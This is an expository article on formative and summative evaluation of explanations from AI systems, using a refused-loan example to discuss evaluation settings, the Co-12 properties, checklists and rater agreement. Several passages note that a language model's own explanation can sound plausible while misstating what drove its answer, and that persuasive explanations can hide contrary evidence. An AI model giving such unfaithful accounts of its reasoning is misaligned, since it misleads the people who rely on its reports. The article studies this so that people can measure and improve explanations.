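# Formative and summative evaluation of explanations given by AI systems

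## What is being evaluated, and what do "formative" and "summative" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them or live with their decisions. In this field, an explanation is information that tells a person how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. It may be a list of the factors behind a refused loan, a highlighted region on a medical scan, or a few sentences of text. Evaluating an explanation means finding out how good it is. People use formative evaluation to improve the explanation or the system that gives it. They use summative evaluation to judge a finished version, for instance to decide whether to release, buy, certify or withdraw it.

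Not every AI system needs to explain its outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Such systems can do without explanations either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people trust the system after long study and use. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can state the goal completely. A lender may want a fair model, but "fair" is too abstract to write into the model in full, so the lender asks for the model's reasons and checks whether they are acceptable.

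### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. One applicant asks for 10,000 euros, and the lender refuses because the model estimates the risk at 31%. The lender could explain the refusal in at least four ways.

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The average risk among applicants is 12%, so this applicant stands 19 points above it. The attribution divides those 19 points among the entries on the form: existing debts add 11, two late payments add 7, a short time in the present job adds 4, and savings take off 3. (Not all attribution methods produce scores that add up like this.)
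- A counterfactual explanation says what change to the input would have changed the output. With debts of 4,000 euros instead of 9,000, the estimated risk would have been 19% and the lender would have granted the loan.
- Similar past cases show how comparable applications turned out. The lender describes three earlier borrowers with much the same income, debts and payment record, two of whom failed to repay.
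- A language model's own explanation is its statement, in words, of why it gave an answer. This is possible only if the lender's model is itself a language model that reads the application. On request it might write that the debts were high for the applicant's income and that the late payments counted against the application.

The first three are more alike than they look. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) treats contrast as a principle behind many formats. If changing one thing changes the output, that thing made the difference. A counterfactual states such a contrast explicitly. Some attribution methods compute many contrasts internally, for example by erasing one region of an image after another and recording how far the decision shifts. Past cases also work by comparison, so the choice of cases matters, and Mueller and colleagues warn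 that randomly chosen examples may not help at all. The refused applicant would probably learn more from one successful application with a risk of 19% than from three more refusals.

A language model's own explanation, by contrast, is more text generated by the same model. The way the model generates this text doesn't guarantee that it accurately describes the computation behind the refusal.

All four explain a single decision. Researchers call such explanations local, and explanations of how the system works overall global. Doshi-Velez and Kim used a rejected loan application as their example of the local kind. The applicant wants a reason for this refusal, whereas a regulator looking for discrimination needs the pattern across all applications. The model might, for example, give great weight to time in the present job, which would disadvantage people who have recently returned to work after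 caring for a child. The local explanations above could all be accurate without revealing that pattern, because time in the job contributed only 4 points in this case.

Local and global explanations may also affect users at different times. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Lamia Alam in which local explanations improved users' immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global ones affected their final judgments of understanding. A questionnaire given right after each decision would have measured only the first effect.

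In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and separated the core system from the explanation attached to it. They pointed out that an explanation can help people use a system but cannot do their task for them. If the lender's staff make poor decisions with the system, the fault may lie in the risk model, the explanation, or both, and the developers cannot tell which to repair from a test of the whole system alone.

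### Where the two terms come from

The words "formative" and "summative" come from the evaluation of school curricula. In 1963 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that evaluation helps education more when it is used to improve a course still in development than when it is used to appraise a product already on the market. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the two terms in a 1967 essay replying to Cronbach. *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), the German version of that essay, first separates the goals of evaluation from its roles. The goals are to answer questions about worth: how well something works, whether it works better than an alternative, and whether it justifies its cost. The procedure is basically the same for a coffee machine, the plans for a house or a curriculum. The evaluator collects data on performance, combines them on a weighted set of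 scales, and justifies the choice of instruments, weights and criteria.

The two roles differ in who needs the results and why. In the formative role, Scriven wrote, the results stay inside the institution developing the curriculum and are used to improve it. The developers might ask whether a draft takes up too much teaching time. In the summative role, the results go to people outside, such as school administrators who must decide whether the finished curriculum improves on the alternatives enough to justify the expense. Scriven rejected Cronbach's ranking of the two. His counterexample was a set of successful but racist primary school books from the late 1950s that schools stopped using only after a negative summative evaluation.

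*Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) recounts the later history of the terms, including their best-known illustration, which Scriven took from the evaluator Robert Stake. Evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste it.

According to MeasuringU, a usability research firm, usability testing, which studies how well people can use a product, took the distinction between formative and summative evaluation from educational theory. The date is uncertain. In the early 1980s, researchers began using controlled experiments from psychology in usability testing. A separate summative method grew out of these experiments, but the Usability Body of Knowledge's *Summative usability testing* states that it is hard to say when. In the same years, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis and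 his students were describing a cycle for software: write a program, test it on its intended users, find out what is wrong, revise, and repeat until performance is satisfactory.

Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Usability and User Experience*, describe two conceptions of usability. The summative conception treats usability as something to measure, through task completion, time and satisfaction. The formative conception treats it as the absence of problems, which evaluators try to find and remove. Practitioners in industry generally use both. Lewis and Sauro explain that the two fit together because repeated testing and revising needs a stopping rule, which a measured target can supply. Without a target, revising stops when the deadline arrives or the budget runs out.

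### Why neither method nor date settles the matter

In usability work, the two words also came to be associated with particular methods and stages of development. These associations are reasonable descriptions of common practice but poor definitions. MeasuringU describes problem-discovery tests as small and informal, with much conversation between observer and participant, and measurement tests as larger and more formal. *Towards the Design of Effective Formative Test Reports* (2005) places formative evaluation during design and development and summative tests at the end. The Silver Sheet's *Human Factors* notes that summative testing of medical devices is a form of validation.

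Suppose the lender asks 40 loan officers to read explanations of past refusals and then predict what the model will do with slightly altered applications. The officers are right 70% of the time. The developers go through the wrong predictions, discover that many officers took "debts" to include mortgages, and rewrite the explanations. The head of lending, who had set 80% as the minimum for release, postpones the launch because of the same result. The study is formative for the developers and summative for the head of lending.

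Scriven allowed for this from the start, noting in his 1967 essay that a well-run field trial of a draft curriculum can become a summative evaluation of the early version. In a later reply to a critic, quoted by Clinton and Hattie, he called the difference "a difference of roles". Clinton and Hattie give the example of a Michelin inspector, whose opinion of a restaurant is summative for the guide's readers and formative for the chef. An evaluation's role can also change without planning. If a budget decision is due and only a formative study is available, the decision-maker will use it as a summative one. This could easily happen to a lender with a fixed launch date.

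The timing of an evaluation does not reliably show whether it is formative or summative either. A summative test may come before release, as the head of lending's did. Formative work may use live cases, as in the "pilot implementation" that *Three Contexts for Evaluating Organizational Usability* describes, where an organisation tries a system in real work before launch to finish its design. Monitoring after release can also be formative for the next version. If the lender counts how many refused applicants telephone because they do not understand their letter, it may then withdraw the letter or improve it. Clinton and Hattie report Scriven's parallel from publishing, where a review judges the first edition of a book and then helps the author to prepare the second.

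The intended decision should nevertheless shape the study. Developers who want to repair an explanation need to know why people misread it, so they benefit from talking to participants. A manager choosing between two explanations needs a measured difference and enough participants to detect it. In MeasuringU's example, a small sample is enough to distinguish completion rates of 80% and 25%, but distinguishing 80% from 85% requires a much larger one. Formative work still requires care. Scriven counted the idea that it can be careless among the fallacies about the two terms, because an inaccurate mid-course correction is likely to send the project in the wrong direction.

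### From explanation to performance

Much work on explainable AI assumes that explanations help users understand a system and that this understanding improves performance. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) presents a more detailed version as an explicit hypothesis, in which explanations that are good and satisfy users enable them to form a good mental model, meaning an understanding of how the system works and where it fails. This model would then enable them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it.

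Evaluators can measure something different at each link, starting with the explanation itself. Independent assessors can judge its quality, which researchers call explanation goodness, before anyone uses it, and a program can check some properties, such as whether an attribution matches what the model did. Once people have worked with the system, they can rate the explanation, and this rating is called explanation satisfaction. Evaluators have to test users' understanding separately. Mueller and colleagues mention asking people directly how the system works and, in another study, asking them for reasons why it might fail. The lender could ask its officers which sorts of applicant the model is likely to misjudge. The later links include trust and reliance, and an increase in either is not always good. If the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, a good explanation should make officers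 trust it less in those cases.

Performance comes at the end of the chain. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the explainable AI programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) stressed the need to measure how the human and the machine perform together, not only separately. For a loan officer, performance could mean the share of loans that the officer and the model together correctly judge as good or bad. The refused applicant does not work with the model, so performance has to mean something else, such as spotting an error in the file or making a successful second application.

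Users have to work to get from an explanation to understanding. An officer who reads that debts added 11 points still has to work out what the model would do with another applicant. Psychologists of learning call this effort self-explanation, and studies of students have found that explaining material to oneself can be an important way of learning it. According to the 2019 review, experiments on explainable AI tacitly leave this effort to their participants. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, use the term in almost the opposite sense when they write that explainable systems are intended to "self-explain" their reasoning. It is best to keep "self-explanation" for the user's effort and to call what a language model writes about its answer "a model's own explanation".

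A good result at one link does not establish a good result at the next. More explanatory material may make people feel that a system is trustworthy without improving their understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) separates satisfaction, comprehension and team performance as levels of evaluation. It cites an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither subjective ratings nor tests of users' mental models are good predictors of how well explanations work in human-AI teams. If so, the lender cannot infer better lending decisions from a satisfaction survey, or even from a quiz that its officers pass.

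### Three settings for a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations into three categories by the people and tasks involved. Later reviews, including the one by Mangold and colleagues, still use this scheme.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains, and computes it. This costs little, and it suits immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The difficulty is choosing the property. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests most appropriate once studies with people had validated the class of model.

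In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. Volunteers could do these tasks with invented loan applications, so the lender would not have to take any officers away from their work.

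Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks, such as loan officers deciding on applications or doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended using as a baseline how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. A loan officer might do better with the software's explanation than with none, but better still with a short note from an experienced colleague. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on the task it is meant for, but it also takes the most time and money.

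The result of a test in any of these settings can be formative or summative, as the lender's case illustrates, because the settings describe how a test runs. Developers often begin with computed checks and end with users, but that order doesn't make the first setting formative or the last summative.

| Setting | Formative use | Summative use |
|---|---|---|
| No people | Developers find that two nearly identical applications receive very different attributions, and change the method | The lender rejects any version whose attributions vary by more than a fixed limit |
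| Lay people, simplified tasks | Volunteers misread the counterfactual, and the developers reword it | The lender adopts whichever of two finished formats gives better predictions |
| Real users, real tasks | One branch tries the explanations on live applications, and the developers revise them before launch | The lender compares officers' decisions with and without explanations, and decides whether to introduce them |

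The choice of setting depends on the claim the test has to support. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to test a claim about a particular application in that application or a closely related task, whereas a claim to have optimised some formal property needs only a computed measure. Researchers have relied heavily on computed measures. Mangold and colleagues cite one survey in which only one paper in five included an evaluation with users, and another, of 62 studies, in which 97% recognised that users need explanations but 41% had no user evaluation.

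## What makes an explanation good?

Researchers have proposed more criteria for good explanations than anyone could test. At a 2025 seminar, Timo Speith presented a count of nearly 250 properties in 160 publications, including synonyms and overlapping terms (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, *Explainability in Focus*). Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reduced the properties in the literature to twelve, which they called the Co-12 because all the names begin with "co". Each property is a matter of degree. Six concern the explanation's content, three its presentation and three its user.

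### The Co-12 and the refused loan

Correctness here means faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. The attribution for the refused applicant assigns 11 points of risk to debts, which is faithful if the debts raised the model's estimate by about that much. An explanation can be faithful even if the decision it explains was bad.

Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Nauta and colleagues sum up correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". They distinguish output-completeness, how fully an explanation accounts for the model's output, from reasoning-completeness, how fully it describes the model's internal workings. The attribution is output-complete because its four entries add up to the full 19-point difference between this applicant and the average. Its reasoning-completeness is low because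 it shows almost nothing about how the model combines debts with income or payment history. An explanation that accounts for outputs may also be unfaithful. For example, a rule such as "refuse anyone with debts above 8,000 euros" might reproduce most of the lender's refusals even though the model reaches them differently.

Consistency requires identical inputs to get identical explanations. An attribution method that relies on random sampling could give debts 11 points today and 8 tomorrow for the same file. Continuity, which most authors call stability, requires similar inputs to get similar explanations. If the applicant had 10 euros more in savings and the estimated risk barely changed, the attribution should barely change too.

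Contrastivity is an explanation's ability to answer "why not?" and "what if?" questions, as the counterfactual does. A letter that mentions "debts, payment history and employment" to every applicant, successful or not, is not contrastive. The last content property, covariate complexity, concerns whether the explanation uses concepts that people understand, such as "late payments" rather than an internal code.

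Compactness concerns the explanation's size; four entries are easier to take in than forty. Composition concerns its format and organisation. Confidence concerns whether it includes information about certainty, such as how certain the model's 31% figure is.

Context, the first of the user properties, is how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs and expertise, and it includes actionability. Nauta and colleagues describe a measure that scores how hard each feature is to change. The score may be infinite, as it is for becoming younger. Paying off 5,000 euros of debt is hard but possible, whereas the applicant can only wait out the two late payments, which added 7 points. Coherence is agreement with what the user already knows and believes. A loan officer expects savings to lower the risk, so an attribution in which savings raised it would look wrong. Controllability is whether the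 user can question or correct the explanation, for example by asking what would happen with a smaller loan.

### Which properties researchers tested

To see how researchers evaluate explanations in practice, Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and another 58% reported a quantitative measurement. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved domain experts.

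Most of the papers with measurements covered only one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 covered exactly one, often coherence. In a slightly larger set of 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues found only two that measured confidence without a user study and two that measured controllability. Reliance on anecdotes declined over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

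*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a later review of metrics that need no users, found a different emphasis. It sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, of which eighteen directly target faithfulness, twelve plausibility and only two consistency. These counts cover proposed metrics and don't show how often they are used. Metrics in the largest group, which covers 119 publications, compare an explanation with one assumed to be correct. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this comparison tends to measure plausibility when the assumed correct explanation comes from human annotators.

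### Faithfulness without plausibility, and the reverse

Nauta and colleagues retell a well-known example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful because the classifier does use the snow, even though highlighting something that isn't part of either animal seems absurd.

Suppose the lender's model had learned to add 9 points of risk to applications submitted after midnight. An attribution that reported this would be faithful but implausible. If the model were a language model, its own explanation might instead mention high debts and late payments, even though the hour of submission had changed the decision. A loan officer would find that explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful.

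An explanation may be implausible because the model reasons badly or because the explanation method misrepresents a model that reasons well. These problems need different fixes, but readers cannot tell them apart from the explanation alone.

Scoring an explanation against human expectations does not show whether it gives the model's actual reasons. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers several models that make the same prediction for different reasons. If a metric has one fixed "correct" explanation per input, that explanation gets the top score whichever model is in use. For example, one lending model might refuse an applicant because of debts and another because of a postal code. If the fixed explanation is "debts", it would get the top score for both models.

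Experiments also show that plausibility and faithfulness can improve independently. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training image models to rely on the intended evidence rather than a planted shortcut. Some made explanations more plausible but improved faithfulness less consistently. Another could make the model more robust but its explanations less faithful. In *CAuSE* (2025), one explainer came closer to explanations written by people, while another agreed better with the classifier it was explaining.

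Faithfulness and plausibility conflict only when the model's reasoning differs from a person's. An explanation of a model that rejects applicants because of their debts can be both faithful and plausible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports human evaluations in which more faithful explanations were no less plausible, although one type of explanation did show a trade-off. It therefore makes sense to measure both.

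Plausibility also depends on who is judging. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning behind it. The paper adds that people often explain the same decision differently, so a single human explanation is a poor standard for ambiguous cases.

### Goodness and what happens in use

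Assessors can judge explanation goodness with a list of questions such as the Goodness Checklist, whereas users report explanation satisfaction on a questionnaire such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, point out that satisfaction, unlike goodness, is always relative to a task.

Assessors who see only the text of an explanation can judge whether it is clear, short and well organised, but they need access to the model to judge whether it is faithful. They also don't know whether it will suit a particular reader. Dodge and Burnett imagine a scientist giving a colleague and a child the same account of quantum computing, which may fail with the child even if it is excellent.

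Judging goodness can cover more explanations than a user study can. Participants in one of Dodge and Burnett's earlier studies saw only 14 decisions in a two-hour session, whereas assessors can run the template that produces explanations on a whole test set. Dodge and Burnett did this with a template that explained predictions of reoffending by counting similar people in the training data. Some of the explanations contradicted the predictions they were meant to support. In one, the system predicted that a person would reoffend and cited eight similar people, but only two of them had reoffended. Such cases were rare enough that a user who saw only a few explanations could easily miss them.

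Understanding, appropriate reliance and joint performance also exist only when someone uses the system. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish what users think they understand from what they actually understand. They also distinguish trust from reliance, because an officer may follow a system without trusting it. One way to observe reliance is to have the officer decide first, then show the model's recommendation and record whether the officer switches. Reliance is appropriate if the officer switches when the model is right and keeps the original decision when it is wrong.

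### Where the criteria conflict

Nauta and colleagues doubt that any method can do well on all twelve properties. The clearest conflict is between completeness and compactness. Suppose the lender shortens the attribution to its two largest entries, debts and late payments. These account for 18 of the 19 points, so the letter looks almost complete. But it omits the 4 points added for a short time in the job and the 3 points subtracted for savings, which nearly cancel out. The applicant therefore doesn't learn that staying in the job might help.

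Length causes another problem when a language model explains its own answers. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) measured how often explanations mentioned factors that had influenced the answer and how often they mentioned factors that had not. Changing the instructions about length improved one measure but worsened the other. A longer explanation may therefore be more complete but less correct.

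According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts. They suggest having a language model put a faithful technical explanation into plain words, but warn that it may leave out causes or invent them. For example, it could turn "Debts added 11 points" into "you have been careless with money", though the lender's model never estimated carelessness. Herman, cited by Nauta and colleagues, proposes first making the explanation correct and complete, then adapting it to the reader. The lender could then compare the letter with the full attribution to see what the simplification left out or changed.

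Persuasiveness is harder to defend as a virtue. Dodge and Burnett devised a deliberately bad remedy for their self-refuting explanations, which was to count only the similar people who reoffended. The new explanations are true and never contradict the prediction, but they are less complete because they hide the evidence against it. The lender would do the same if it told the applicant about the two earlier borrowers who failed to repay but not the third, who repaid. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. A more persuasive explanation can therefore be worse for an officer whose job includes catching the model's mistakes.

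Attribution methods cannot always give explanations that are both actionable and stable. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the person can make and that achieves enough for them, whenever such a change exists. They call it robust if the attribution varies continuously with the input. They proved that, under mild conditions on how people value outcomes, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

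An attribution that changes smoothly with the input cannot always show applicants how to get a loan. Suppose the lender's model also considers the repayment period and, with everything else fixed, accepts periods of up to 36 months or of at least 84. The estimated risk is highest at 60 months, and applicants can change the period by at most 24 months. Someone who asks for 59 months can reach 36 but not 84, so the advice must be to shorten the period. Someone who asks for 61 months can reach 84 but not 36, so the advice must be to lengthen it. If the attribution changes smoothly between these two periods, it must pass through zero, where it gives an applicant no direction even though a different period would get them the loan.

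The theorem also covers counterfactuals, because they too are lists of changes to the input. Linear models are an exception, and Fokkema and colleagues discuss offering several directions at once as another way around the theorem's limits.

### Different uses, different weights

If no explanation can satisfy every criterion, some criteria must take priority. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that the choice should depend on what the user wants the explanation for. It lists twelve criteria, which overlap with the Co-12 but include additions such as translucence, or whether an explanation makes its own limitations clear. It also lists six contexts of use: improving a model, assessing its capability, supporting decisions, adapting its settings, learning about a subject, and auditing.

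Thirty-five experts on explainable AI each considered one of five applications, such as evaluating loan applications, and rated the importance of every criterion in each context from 1 to 5. Then 32 crowd workers with investing experience completed training tasks that taught them the criteria, and did the same for an investment assistant. They skipped the model improvement context, for which most lacked the experience.

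The experts' ratings of the criteria changed with the context but not significantly with the application. This suggests that an auditor of a lending model needs an explanation more like the one an auditor of a medical model needs than the one a loan officer needs. Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall (4.31), followed by translucence (4.27) and communicating uncertainty (4.20). Compactness (3.22) and novelty (2.93) had the lowest. The combined ratings of both groups for three of the contexts show how much the priorities changed.

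| Criterion | Assessing capability | Supporting decisions | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Communicates uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Actionability | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |

Completeness was rated almost a full point higher for auditing than for decision support. Ratings of faithfulness varied much less and never fell below 4, so the survey gives little support for sacrificing faithfulness for other qualities. The two groups also disagreed about personalisation, which the experts rated at 3.14 and the crowd workers at 3.88.

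These are opinions from two small samples about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues caution that actual behaviour may differ. The six contexts also leave out the refused applicant, who wants the decision changed. Actionability would probably matter more to that person than it did overall (3.72). Stumpf and colleagues object that the list of criteria is too technical and omits trust, reliance, mental effort and team performance.

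### Could one score replace the list?

A single score would let researchers rank methods and buyers compare products, and developers could train models to raise it. Liao and colleagues propose calculating one by multiplying an explanation's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance in the context, then adding up the results.

Suppose the lender scores two explanations out of 10. The full attribution gets 9 for faithfulness, 9 for completeness and 4 for ease of understanding, while a short letter gets 8, 4 and 10. The attribution has the higher weighted average with the auditing weights from the table (7.6 to 7.2), but the letter has the higher one with the decision-support weights (7.6 to 7.3). The method therefore gives each explanation a separate score for each context.

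The sum also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. A fluent but invented explanation that scores 2 for faithfulness and 10 for each of the other two criteria averages 7.1 for decision support, only slightly below the full attribution. Requiring a minimum score for faithfulness would prevent this, but the evaluation would then no longer depend on the sum alone.

The best evidence for a general score comes from people's ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants rated counterfactuals on five dimensions, and a single underlying factor explained 74.1% of the variation. People seem to form one overall impression, so researchers can reasonably average the ratings into one number. However, that number measures perceived quality, which can differ greatly from faithfulness, as the midnight applications show.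 The study also found no automatic metric, or consistent combination of metrics, that could reliably replace the ratings.

Automatic metrics also disagree, even when they are supposed to measure the same criterion. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different metrics rank explanation methods, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. One faithfulness metric had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, and two had no correlation with any other. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found correlations of 0.45 and 0.43 between a new faithfulness metric and two established ones when the task was to choose among four methods. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, cites the LATEC benchmark, which applied 20 metrics to 17 methods and got conflicting rankings. A lender whose total score relies on one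 of these metrics might choose a different explanation method if it used another.

Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for composite scores but no agreement on how to combine the parts. They also found few metrics with a clear threshold for "good". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Nauta and colleagues suggest a radar chart with one axis for each property. Developers can act on such a chart because they can see, for example, that an explanation with an average score of 7.1 has a faithfulness score of 2.

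## What can checklists tell developers before anyone uses the system?

Early in a project, developers may have no measurements to chart, but they can still check an explanation against a list of questions. This takes an afternoon and requires no users. The DARPA explainable AI programme produced two such instruments. Assessors use the Explanation Goodness Checklist to judge the quality of an explanation, and the Self-Explanation Scorecard to judge how much a system helps users who are trying to work out how it behaves.

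### Seven yes-or-no items

Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman published the Checklist as an appendix to *Metrics for Explainable AI*. The assessor answers yes or no to whether the explanation

1. helps them understand how the system works;
2. is satisfying;
3. is detailed enough;
4. is complete enough;
5. is actionable, which here means that it helps them know how to use the system;
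6. lets them know how accurate or reliable the system is;
7. lets them know how trustworthy the system is.

The assessors should be researchers or domain experts who did not build the system, because they are checking the developers' claim that the explanations are good. Developers can also use the list while designing, but their own answers are weak evidence. In *Position*, Dodge and Burnett warn against "I methodology", in which designers rely on their own assumptions about what users need. For example, a developer at the lender knows that "debts" excludes mortgages and will find that entry detailed enough, but many of the loan officers misread it.

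The Checklist is good at finding information missing from an explanation. Suppose an outside credit analyst applies it to the attribution for the refused applicant. The analyst might accept the level of detail but would have to answer no to item 6, because none of the four entries shows how often the model is wrong. The developers could fix this the same day by adding a line on how many past borrowers with a similar estimated risk failed to repay.

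Most of the checklist's items concern how the system works in general, so an assessor has to reword them to judge the explanation of a single refusal. Item 6 covers the accuracy of the system, but no item covers faithfulness, the accuracy of the explanation itself. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, an online guide to the instrument, does list accuracy about the thing explained as a mark of a good explanation, but assessors would need access to the model to judge it.

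The items also closely resemble those of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, the questionnaire for users. It is unclear what an assessor with no task to do would mean by calling an explanation "satisfying".

### Would two assessors agree?

If two analysts give different answers about the same letter, the result depends on which one the lender asked. XAITK notes that researchers have evaluated the Checklist's validity but that data on its reliability would still be useful. The detailed validation figures in *Metrics for Explainable AI* are for the Satisfaction Scale.

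Low agreement between raters of explanations in other studies is a reason for concern. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. In *CARRE* (2026), four independent raters scored a language model's explanations of why customers might leave a company and what to do about it. Alpha ranged from 0.003 to 0.175 across four criteria, too low for the researchers to draw firm conclusions from the ratings. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated explanations of a neural network on seven criteria, and average alpha was 0.02.

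In defense of its ratings, that second paper reports that pairs of evaluators were within one point of each other 78% of the time, and it attributes the low alpha to experts and non-experts using the scale differently. A strict assessor and a lenient one could rank two letters in the same order while giving them different marks. If so, the lender should have the same people assess both letters and should not compare one person's answers with another's. Averaging over many assessors helps only somewhat. Combining all nine evaluators raised another measure of agreement from 0.07 to 0.38, where 1 is again perfect. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* collected about 24 sets of ratings per explanation and also found low agreement between individuals, with better but still modest reliability for averages.

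All three studies used graded scales, so they don't show how reliable seven yes-or-no items are. Replacing people with language models is not an easy solution. *CARRE* used two models as judges, and one gave an average actionability score of 5.00 out of 5. A judge that gives practically every explanation the top score cannot help developers choose between them. *CARRE* treats these scores as interim evidence until its researchers can run a better study with people.

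The reasons people give for their checklist answers may be more useful to developers than the answers themselves. In *A qualitative investigation of explanation goodness in a biomedical AI system*, Johs (2024) showed biomedical researchers four explanatory texts and had them think aloud, complete the Checklist and explain each choice. Johs then interviewed them about the criteria, including relevance, which has no item of its own on the Checklist. Johs had found that relevance was among the concepts used most often to measure explanation quality in research on case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves problems by looking up similar past ones. The lender could do something similar with three or four analysts. If an analyst answered "Not complete enough, because I can't see the income", the developers would know what to add, which they couldn't learn from "no" alone.

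Dodge and Burnett still see a need for such assessments, because a project involves far more design decisions than anyone can test with users. The lender has to decide how many past borrowers to describe, how similar they must be and whether to round the points of risk. Most of these choices will get an expert's judgement or no evaluation at all. But an expert's judgement has no unit of measurement, so although Dodge and Burnett expected most people to agree that their deliberately one-sided explanation was worse than the original, they could not measure how much worse it was.

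### How users explain a system to themselves

The Scorecard starts from users' self-explanation. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), the fullest account of the instrument, also discusses this under the broader term sensemaking. Loan officers, for example, are more likely to guess how a model works, and revise the guess when the model surprises them, than to simply receive an explanation, understand it and then perform better. The paper criticises the second account as "spoon feeding".

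The paper draws on experiments from the 1970s in which people remembered material better if they had processed its meaning than if they had attended only to its surface features. It also draws on the research on students who explain material to themselves and on decades of work on tutoring software. According to the tutoring work, an effective tutor helps learners compare cases, fit scattered facts into a general picture and reflect on experience. An officer who sees only "debts 11, late payments 7" has nothing to compare, but adding one borrower about whom the model was wrong provides a case for comparison.

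People are also poor judges of whether their effort has succeeded. Mueller and colleagues point to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Having to explain something can reduce this overconfidence. *How generating explanations affects individuals' perceptions* (2021) started from that finding in its study of written explanations of AI weather forecasting. The lender could therefore have its officers write down what the model does with late payments before asking them how well they understand the model.

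### The loan at seven levels

In *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) offered the scorecard as a way to describe and compare how developers support this effort. The 2023 version has a null level and seven numbered levels. Suppose the users are the lender's officers. The lender has also run the model on people who borrowed before it was in use, because the lender can never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

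- Null: the officer sees "refused, estimated risk 31%" and can only guess why.
- Level 1, surface features: the officer sees what the model took into account. The attribution belongs here.
- Level 2, successes: the officer also sees cases the model got right, such as two earlier borrowers whom it rates at 29% and 34% and who did fail to repay.
- Level 3, failures: the officer sees a borrower whom the model rates at 28% but who repaid in full. Such cases can disprove a mistaken idea of how the model works, and they warn against trusting it too much.
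- Level 4, the AI's reasoning: the officer gets the rules or logic behind the decisions. For instance, risk rises steeply once debts exceed a quarter of yearly income, and a late payment counts for more if it is recent.
- Level 5, diagnosis of failures: the officer learns why the model was wrong about the borrower who repaid. That borrower was self-employed, and the model counts every new contract as a new job.
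- Level 6, exploration: the officer can see how changes would affect the result. Reducing the debts from 9,000 to 4,000 euros brings the risk down to 19%, while doubling the savings still leads to a refusal.
- Level 7, interactive adaptation: the officer tells the system that a new contract is not a new job. The system improves its model and its explanations in response, and the officer comes to understand it better through the exchange.

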